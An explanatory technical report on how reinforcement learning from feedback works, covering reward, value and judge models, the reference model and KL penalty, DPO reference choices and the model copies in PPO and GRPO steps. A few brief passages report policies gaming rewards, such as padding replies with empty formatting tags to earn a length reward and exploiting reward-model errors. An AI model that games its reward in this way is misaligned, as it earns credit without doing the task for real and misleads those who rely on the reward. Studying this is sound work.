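| Verifier | A reward from a fixed rule | Nothing | Full reward, because 180 is right |
| Judge | Text that ends in a verdict | Ordinary language model training, sometimes with extra training in judging | A comment that points out the error in the second step |

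The value model is the easiest to confuse with a reward model, since both output a single number. In both *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and InstructGPT, the value model started as a copy of the reward model. The names overlap too, since *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls the reward model's head a "value head".

A value model's correct output depends on the policy, unlike a reward model's. Suppose the policy improves and now earns the reward 95 percent of the time after the first step of the multiplication. The correct value at that point rises from 0.7 to 0.95, although the text and the reward for each finished reply stay the same. The value model therefore trains alongside the policy, while the reward model normally stays frozen.

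Outcome reward models are harder to distinguish from value models. Lambert traces them to the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. That paper called its trained models "verifiers", but in this report a verifier is a program. An outcome reward model makes a prediction at every token of a solution, and every token is labelled by whether the final answer was correct. If all the training solutions came from one policy, the best prediction at any token is the share of solutions with the same text up to that point that end in a correct answer. A value model for that policy should output the same share if a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Lambert distinguishes the two by what they are trained on, which is a fixed set of labelled solutions for an outcome reward model and the current policy's replies for a value model.

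The term "outcome reward model" is also used for models that don't fit the definition. Some researchers train a model with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The result differs from an ordinary reward model only in the source of its labels, and Lambert classes it as one because it gives one score per reply and learns from comparisons.

Process reward models need a label for each reasoning step, which takes more work to collect. Each label shows whether the step is correct, but a correct step may not help reach the answer. Lambert notes that these models have traditionally used the language model's head to output a grade as a token at the end of each step, so a grader doesn't need a new head.

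### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that grades by writing text. The usual method needs no training. Developers give the model the user's question and two replies, with instructions to compare them, explain the comparison and end with a fixed code showing which reply is better or that they tie. Lambert quotes one such prompt, written for the MT-Bench evaluation, which also includes an instruction to ignore the replies' order and length.

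A judge can also produce a number without writing an explanation. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a model that takes a prompt, a reply and a principle, such as clarity, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the reply satisfies the principle. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". If those probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, the reward is log 8, or 2.08. *RLBFF* classes this as a scalar reward model, although the reward is calculated from token probabilities.

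The label is reasonable, because the calculation is the same as a reward model's. The model turns token scores into probabilities by dividing by a common total, and that total cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

log π(Yes) − log π(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

where u_Yes and u_No are the rows of the unembedding matrix for those two tokens. Subtracting one row from the other gives a single row of weights, exactly like w in the reward model. A language model with a suitable question in its prompt therefore already computes a score of the same form as a reward model's. What a reward model adds is training that makes the score predict people's preferences. One difference is that zero now has a meaning: the model considers "Yes" and "No" equally probable.

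*RLBFF* also describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes about a hundred times as long. Because it is so slow, the developers trained only one, using the data that had worked best for the faster models.

The extra computation doesn't guarantee a better grader. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, which has 1,865 prompts in six areas, a grader usually has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork had the best overall score, 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model, scored 79.5 as a judge, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Gemini was clearly better than the Skywork model at mathematics, however, scoring 89.8 against 77.6. The judges did worse partly because they rated replies from 1 to 10 and often gave several the same rating. These models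 are from 2025, and the results don't show how current ones would compare.

### Models that grade their own replies

A self-rewarding model uses the same weights to generate replies and to grade them. It generates several replies to a prompt, then grades each one in response to a second prompt. The replies with the highest and lowest grades become a pair for preference training. The updated model generates and grades the replies in the next round.

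A self-rewarding model produces the same kind of output as any other language model, even during the part of each round when it serves as the reward model. A separate reward model stays the same during reinforcement learning, so a rise in reward means that the policy's replies now score higher on a fixed scale. When a self-rewarding model's average grade rises, its replies may have improved or its grading may have become more lenient, and developers need an outside measure to tell which.

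The shared weights could also lead the model to make the same mistakes in both tasks. If it has learned a false claim, it may write the claim and then approve it. Malik and colleagues found some indirect evidence of such a bias. They gave reward models replies from eight language models to 977 prompts and compared how the reward models ranked the replies. Reward models built from Tülu models ranked Tülu's replies higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. The pattern held among reward models with the same training data. The effect was small, though, and these reward models were separate from the models whose replies they graded. The experiment also doesn't show how such a bias would develop over several rounds of self-grading.

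### What the starting weights carry over

A reward model's starting checkpoint also affects how well it works. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several versions of two language models, using the same mixture of preference data. The best reward model trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9 on a benchmark. The best one from Tülu 3's SFT model, which descends from that base model, scored 68.2, and the best from Meta's own assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 72.8. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best scores were 68.2 from the base model and 73.3 from the assistant. OpenAI's team found little difference between starting points for InstructGPT, but they used older models and a different measure.

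A reward model can also inherit values from its starting weights. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma, Google's family of open models. Each reward model scored possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study sorted the words using two lists from psychology. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

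For positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

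This comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting model, because three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, none of the Llama ones has more than 8 billion, and their training data vary. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap appeared again. It was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove it. But a reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the others remained after 100,000 pairs.

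These reward models all started from assistants, so post-training could have introduced the bias. To check, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities the language models themselves gave to the words. The same difference between Llama and Gemma appeared in both the assistants and the base models, which supports the claim in the paper's title. The evidence is strongest for short answers and these two kinds of value. It doesn't show how much the bias would change the long replies of a policy trained against such a reward model. If it does have an effect, the bias could reach the policy through both the policy's own starting weights and the reward model's.

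### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The most accurate reward model on a benchmark isn't necessarily the best one to train with. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 replies from that SFT model, which is called best-of-N sampling. The last two columns give average scores on two overlapping but different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

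| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tülu checkpoints, with Tülu preference data included | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tülu SFT model, with only Skywork's preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones from the Tülu SFT model | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

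The reward models from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 replies, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 67.9 produced a policy that scored 60.4. A very poor reward model did harm, however (last row).

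Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They call such a model "on-policy", a third use of the term, which here describes the origin of the reward model's weights rather than of the replies. Their experiment compared lineages within one model family. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and they used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. All three reward models from outside the Tülu lineage also started from the same checkpoint, so the problem may be specific to that checkpoint. Repeating those runs with a weaker KL penalty gave the same result.

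The cause is unclear. The Llama-based reward models graded the SFT model's replies well, which suggests that the problem began once PPO had moved the policy away from that model. Preference data matter too, as the second row shows. Those reward models came from the right lineage, but their training prompts differed from the ones in the PPO run, and they produced worse policies than the nine above them.

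Scores on the original RewardBench were also a poor guide to training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers take the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a checkpoint from their own policy's lineage. They consider their own benchmark a good guide for best-of-N sampling, where the policy doesn't change. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-N results.

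## What is the reference model, and is it the same as the fine-tuned model?

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, but other language models can fill the role. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference as "usually the supervised fine-tuned model" and says it supplies fluency and a sense of which replies are reasonable.

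### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

J(π_θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

where the average reward is over replies y that the policy itself writes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of which policy is best. The proof starts from a candidate:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

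Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π_θ) = β log Z(x) − β D_KL( π_θ ‖ π* )

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

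Suppose the reference model gives two replies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the numerators are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × e = 0.54, so the second reply's probability rises to 0.54 / 1.34, or 0.40. With β = 0.5, its numerator is 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and its probability rises to 0.65. With β = 0.1, its probability rises above 0.999.

At β = 1, a policy that always gave the second reply would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, for a total of −0.61. A policy identical to the reference would total 0.20. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.11, for a total of about 0.30.

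Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, because Z(x) grows by the same factor as the numerators. A reward model's scores therefore don't need a natural zero. Their scale matters, though, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This makes β values from different papers hard to compare unless the rewards have similar ranges.

If the reference model gives a reply a probability of 0, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward. Language models almost never give a probability of exactly 0, so the optimal policy can favour replies that are very rare under the reference model. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reply with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward only 0.41 higher to become as likely as a reply with a reference probability near 1. A real training run may never reach this optimum, because the policy has to generate a reply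 before it can learn from its reward, and it would initially generate this one about once in a billion attempts.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward about each reply, and π* is the posterior. In the example with β = 1, the two replies have prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the evidence favours the second by a factor of e, and the posterior probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40.

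On this reading, the KL penalty does more than guard against a flawed reward model. Without it, the policy that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-reward reply, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and argue that a language model should normally keep a range of good replies. They concede that only the single best output might matter in tasks such as translation, but see benefits in keeping the full distribution even there.

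The effect is clearest when several replies earn the same reward. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to two correct replies with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a reward of 0 to an incorrect reply with 0.6. With a very small β, the optimum gives the correct replies probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves their 3-to-1 ratio in the reference. With β at 0, every split between the two correct replies earns the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then contains nothing about the starting model, which risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. A theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that, without the KL term, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start.

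The Bayesian reading explains the optimal policy better than the training process. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF runs, and that it offers little help in choosing β. The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping a run once the policy reaches a chosen divergence. At the same divergence, runs with the penalty scored higher on the reward model but no higher on the true reward.

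### Which models fill the role

When reinforcement learning starts directly from a base model, as it did for R1-Zero, there is no SFT model, so the base model is the natural first reference. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a range of open base models this way, with a KL penalty in the objective.

Developers who have preference pairs but no SFT model can make a reference model by fine-tuning a base model on the preferred replies. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open base models, before running DPO (*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, 2024). Their reference model was an SFT model because it was produced by supervised fine-tuning, although its training examples came from preference data.

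The reference can also be a recent version of the policy, as in DeepSeek-R1. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes sDPO, a method that divides the preference data into parts and updates the reference during training. Other researchers have used stronger models, or several models at once, as the reference.

### How much the choice matters in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss contains the same β and π_ref. Liu, Liu and Cohan used DPO to test how closely a policy should stay to its reference in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They used 64,000 preference pairs to train two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other Tülu 2, which is built on Llama 2. Each SFT model was also the reference for its own training run. The scores are length-corrected win rates in percent against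 GPT-4, which was also the judge.

| β | Mistral | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

Earlier projects with these models used a β of 0.1, five to ten times the best values here. But the margin for error is narrow, since halving Tülu 2's best β put its score below the SFT model's.

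Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the token probabilities. As β fell, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed drastically, some by a factor of about 22,000 (10 in log-probability). The KL penalty covers the whole reply, so it does little to stop extreme changes in a few tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-reply token lost the most probability, and replies generally got longer.

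They also removed the reference by replacing the ratio π_θ / π_ref in the loss with π_θ alone. They proved that this corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. A reference that gives every possible reply the same probability leads to the same objective, because the policy's KL divergence from it is a constant minus the policy's entropy. Without the reference, the Mistral model's best score fell from 16.25 to 12.84 and its replies were about twice as long.

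Other methods make up for the missing reference. SimPO, for example, divides each reply's log-probability by its length and requires a minimum gap between the better and worse reply. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned SimPO and DPO separately on four models. SimPO scored clearly higher on the two they had fine-tuned from base models (34.7 against 24.8 percent for Qwen2.5 7B), and DPO scored slightly higher on the two that were already assistants. Together with the result from Liu and colleagues, this suggests that preference training needs some restraint on the policy, but this restraint doesn't have to come from a reference model.

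Liu and colleagues next tried stronger references. With Mistral's own 7B assistant in the role, the Mistral policy's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. With Llama 3 70B Instruct, a much stronger model, it was only 15.37. Tülu 2 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 11.17 with Llama 3 and 7.85 with the Mistral assistant. (Llama 3 and Tülu 2 have different tokenizers. This is possible in DPO because, as Lambert shows in a code example, the loss needs only each reply's total log-probability from the reference.)

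Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong reference helps only if it resembles the policy. Their evidence for this is limited because it comes from only two policies, and Tülu 2's gain from 10.46 to 11.17 is smaller than the sampling error of roughly one point expected with 804 test prompts. The harm from a poorly matched reference is clearer, since Tülu 2 degenerated at every β of 0.1 or below when the Mistral assistant was its reference.

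In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested whether combining reference models improves DPO. The policy was a Qwen2.5 assistant with 0.5 billion parameters, and the seven references had between 0.5 and 14 billion. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, gave better results than every method that combined them. On a second dataset, one combination came out slightly ahead. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that developers should treat the reference as little more than a check on coherence, since the policy learns mostly from the preference pairs.

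That conclusion is limited because they only counted how often the policy gave the preferred reply a higher probability per token, and did not judge any replies it wrote. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a similar count for the Mistral model rose from 60.5 to 70.4 percent when β fell from 0.01 to 0.005, while the win rate fell from 16.25 to 12.36. A reference could therefore affect the replies a lot without the effect showing up in this kind of accuracy.

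### References that follow the policy

A fixed reference makes further improvement increasingly expensive, because the policy pays for its whole distance from the starting point. Developers can avoid this by copying the policy's current weights into the reference, and the formula for the optimum shows the effect. If a run with β₁ reaches its optimum and that policy becomes the reference for a second run with β₂ and the same rewards, the result is proportional to

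π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β₁ ) · exp( r(x, y) / β₂ )

In the two-reply example, a second run at β = 1 would take the second reply from 0.40 to 0.65, which is where a single run at β = 0.5 ends. In general, k runs at the same β have the same optimum as one run at β / k. Updating the reference therefore gradually weakens the constraint on the policy, while each run still limits how far the policy can move at once.

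Gorbatovski and colleagues tested two ways to update the reference model during DPO training, under the name TR-DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every fixed number of steps, and a soft update blends a share α of the policy's weights into the reference after every step. Their best results with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model came from soft updates with α between 0.5 and 0.6 and from hard updates every 512 steps. With α = 0.6, the original reference makes up only about 1 percent of the blend after five steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes much more than it limits the policy's final distance from the SFT model.

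With Llama 3 8B, TR-DPO scored 9.5 points higher than ordinary DPO on a general benchmark. GPT-4 also rated its replies higher at the same KL divergence from the original SFT model. This suggests that distance from the SFT model isn't harmful in itself. Pan and colleagues object that frequently updating the reference model weakens its regularising effect and leads DPO to weight all preference pairs nearly equally.

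Their own method, Pre-DPO, updates the reference once and sends the policy back to the start. They run DPO or SimPO on an SFT model, keep the result as the reference, and then train the original SFT model again with DPO on the same pairs. The weight that DPO gives each pair is

λ = σ( β · (reference's gap − policy's gap) )

where each gap is the log-probability of the better reply minus that of the worse one. If the policy and reference are identical, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If the reference comes from an earlier run and its gap is 10 larger than the policy's, the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.73, and if its gap is 10 smaller, the weight is 0.27. The second run thus concentrates on pairs that the first run managed to learn.

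Pre-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.5 points on average. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Pre-DPO scored 39.3, compared with 36.3 for one pass of DPO and 35.2 for two, so the gain wasn't simply due to more training.

The formula for repeated runs can't explain these gains. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best β was 0.005 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. Together these are equivalent to a single run at 0.0049, almost the same as the first run alone, yet the score rose from 24.8 to 27.4. Real runs don't reach the optimum, so the order and weight of the training pairs can still matter. Evidence for the reweighting explanation is mixed. Pan and colleagues split a dataset in half and expected a reference to work better on the half it had trained on. It did on one half (13.9 against 12.9), but the difference was negligible on the other (14.1 against 13.8).

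*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that with a fixed reference model, the KL term can come to dominate the reinforcement learning objective after a few hundred steps. To address this, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy, which can help a stalled run improve again.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used such resets to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained it in eight consecutive runs, with β at 0.0001, and reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Extending the first run made coding scores drop sharply, but resetting and continuing with the same settings produced further gains. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored state, which tracks recent updates, so the experiment doesn't show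 how much the new reference alone contributed.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs a reference

Several teams that train reasoning models have set β to 0, which removes the reference model from the objective. Their rewards come from verifiers, which weakens one argument for the penalty, because a rule for checking answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Training without a reference model also requires one fewer copy of the model in memory and one fewer pass over each reply.

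The most direct evidence for removing it comes from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Hu and colleagues compared runs of the 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the reward, a KL term in the loss, and neither. The run with neither had the best average score and the longest replies. They report that both KL terms slowed training and used computation that could have gone towards improving the reward.

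*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, also has no KL term in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) copied that choice for training with very long replies. According to *Scaling Up RL*, *DAPO* and similar work argue that a model naturally moves far from its starting point when it learns to reason at length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that Dr. GRPO (another GRPO variant) and Xiaomi's MiMo also omitted the KL term and still got strong results, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and reported large improvements. These projects differ in many ways besides β, so their success shows only that both choices can work.

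Training can also fail without the reference model. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The same project shows that a policy can exploit rule-based rewards too. When the developers added a reward for length, the policy sometimes earned it by repeating empty formatting tags.

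*Scaling Up RL* makes a broader case for keeping the KL penalty. With no penalty (β = 0), the policy's entropy fell sharply early in the run, which left less variety for reinforcement learning to choose from. Setting β to 0.0001 reduced the problem. Two methods that don't need a reference model also reduced it, so the result doesn't show that the KL penalty is essential. NVIDIA's team argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models, and that a model that can already reason well benefits from staying near its starting point.

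Two other experiments count against that explanation. Hu and colleagues also got their best results without a KL loss when they started from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 assistant. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. After a first stage with β = 0.001, it continued training with either the same β or β = 0. When β stayed at 0.001, the policy moved rapidly back towards the reference, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition barely improved. The released models used β = 0 in every stage.

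The strength of the penalty may explain the disagreement better than the starting checkpoint does. Skywork's β was ten times NVIDIA's, and Skywork's second stage still measured the penalty from the original model, whereas NVIDIA's team reset the reference. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, NVIDIA's β of 0.0001 hardly limits how far the policy can move towards correct replies. At the optimum, the penalty mainly preserves the variety among those replies, as in the example with two correct replies. This is consistent with the higher entropy that NVIDIA's team observed.

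With verifier rewards, the penalty seems optional, and it can be kept at a small value if a run is unstable. The case for removing it is weaker with a learned reward model, because the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. These experiments date from 2025 and used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

When β is 0, PPO and GRPO still limit each update relative to the old policy, the snapshot that generated the current batch of replies. Developers may also keep a reference model only for measurement. Skywork's team plotted the KL divergence from the original model even for the run where it didn't affect training.

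### The reference and the teacher

On-policy distillation, the last stage of several 2026 recipes, also uses a KL divergence between the policy (the student) and a second model (the teacher), which is usually frozen. Training minimises D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_teacher ) on replies that the student generates. The goal is to bring the student as close to the teacher as possible, whereas a reference model only limits how far the policy moves away from it while being trained to increase reward.

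If the reward is always 0, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective is the reference itself. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference then has nothing to learn, but a student that starts as a different model can still learn a great deal when its teacher is the reference. Suppose the student gives two replies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The student's KL divergence from the teacher starts at 1.36 nats and should fall towards 0 during training. In an ordinary reinforcement learning run, the divergence from the reference starts at 0 and rises as the policy learns.

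Distillation is equivalent to KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β set to 1 and a reward of log( π_teacher / π_ref ), which measures how much more probable the teacher makes a reply than the reference does. With these choices, π_ref cancels and the objective becomes −D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_teacher ). In the example, with the student's starting weights as the reference, the rewards for the two replies are log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 and log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, and the optimum is exactly the teacher's probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9.

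A reference can therefore act as a teacher if the policy starts from a different model. This happened in Skywork's second stage, where the KL term pulled the policy back toward a model that earlier training had moved it away from. It probably also explains part of the gain that Liu and colleagues got from a stronger reference. With a β of 10, the optimum is close to the reference whatever the preference data contain, and the Mistral policy still improved from 7.57 to 18.74. Its best score with that reference was 20.25, just below the reference's own 20.55.

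## Which copy of the model does what in a reinforcement learning step?

A reinforcement learning run can use four copies of the same language model, all starting with identical weights. Three are the current policy, the old policy (the snapshot used to generate the current batch of replies) and the reference model. The fourth runs in the generation engine, a separate program such as vLLM that generates replies faster than the training software can.

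One step of PPO or GRPO goes as follows:

1. The engine writes replies to a batch of prompts, often several per prompt.
2. A reward model or verifier gives each reply a reward.
3. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a reply turned out than expected.
4. The trainer runs the finished replies through the old policy and the reference model, and stores the probability each one gives to every token.
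5. It computes the same probabilities under the current policy and forms the loss.
6. It updates the current policy. Steps 5 and 6 can repeat several times on the same replies.
7. The updated weights replace the old policy's, and the engine receives a copy of them for the next batch.

The trainer doesn't need to keep a separate copy of the old policy's weights in memory. The old policy is identical to the current policy before the first update on a batch, so the trainer can compute the old policy's probabilities then and store only those. Lambert therefore counts three models of the policy's size for PPO (the current policy, the reference model and the value model) and two for GRPO, which has no value model.

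### The policy gradient and the clipped ratio

The basic formula for the update is the policy gradient:

g = E[ A_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ]

Here A_t is the advantage of token t, and ∇ log π_θ is the direction of weight change that makes the token more probable. Training therefore makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. The formula includes only the current policy, so it assumes that this policy also wrote the replies.

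That assumption fails after one update. Generating replies is slow, so developers would like to use each batch several times, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the plain formula often makes destructively large changes to the policy. Their algorithm, PPO, brings in the old policy through a ratio:

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / π_old(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

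PPO maximises

J_PPO = E[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The ratio corrects for who wrote the replies: if the current policy would now write a token 1.2 times as often as the old policy did, the token counts 1.2 times. When the two policies are identical, the ratio is 1 and its gradient equals ∇ log π_θ, so the first update on each batch is the plain policy gradient.

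Suppose ε is 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, so it no longer pushes the token's probability up. For a token with a negative advantage, the downward push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. Because the formula takes a minimum, it doesn't clip changes in the wrong direction. For example, if a token with a negative advantage has a ratio of 1.5, training still lowers its probability. Clipping itself never pulls a probability back towards the old policy's value.

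Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 with no clipping and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. The best average with a KL penalty instead of clipping was 0.74. "PPO with a KL penalty" can refer to this penalty, which measures distance from the old policy, or to the one used in RLHF, which measures distance from the reference model.

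### What GRPO changes

In PPO, the advantage depends on the value model. In the simplest case, if the value model predicted a reward of 0.7 from the text so far and the reply earned 1, the advantage is 0.3. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaces that forecast with the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

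If one of four replies is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the correct reply gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58. If all four replies earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards on that prompt don't change the policy.

The GRPO objective averages over the G replies and over the T_i tokens in each:

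J_GRPO = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t { min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β k_{i,t} } ]

The last term, k, estimates the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference model at each token:

k = π_ref / π_θ − log( π_ref / π_θ ) − 1

The current policy appears in both the ratio and the KL term, the old policy only in the ratio, and the reference model only in the KL term. The engine's copy isn't in the formula because the objective treats the replies as samples from the old policy.

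The general version of the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* updates the three copies at different intervals. The current policy changes at every update, the old policy once per batch, and the reference model only at the start of each outer round, which spans many batches. The paper's run used 64 replies per question, a β of 0.04 and one update per batch.

### One token under three copies

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 under the reference model, 0.30 under the old policy and 0.36 under the current policy. The clipping ratio is 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2, and the KL term is 0.20/0.36 − log(0.20/0.36) − 1 = 0.143. The reference model has no effect on the first number, and the old policy has none on the second. The same token at four points in the run:

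| Point in the run | Reference | Old policy | Current policy | Ratio | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update of the run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| First update on a later batch | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.072 |
| Later update on that batch | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.143 |
| First update on the next batch | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.143 |

At the first update, all the copies are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the KL term is 0. Each new batch resets the ratio to 1, because the old policy becomes a copy of the current one. The KL term doesn't reset, because the reference model hasn't changed.

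Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but these changes can add up. If every batch raised the token's probability by the full 20 percent, it would go from 0.20 to 0.86 in eight batches without passing the clipping limit. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model in total.

With one update per batch, the ratio is 1 whenever the trainer computes it, so clipping never takes effect. As documented in June 2026, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* defaults to one update per batch and a β of 0, which removes the reference model. With these defaults, only the current policy and the engine's copy have separate roles.

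### When "reference policy" means the old policy

The same documentation page mixes up the two frozen copies. It says clipping stops updates from straying too far from "the reference policy", but the formula just above divides by π_old. The wording was already in an April 2025 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. TRL went from version 1.6.0 in June 2026 to 1.10.0 in August, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, so the sentence may have changed.

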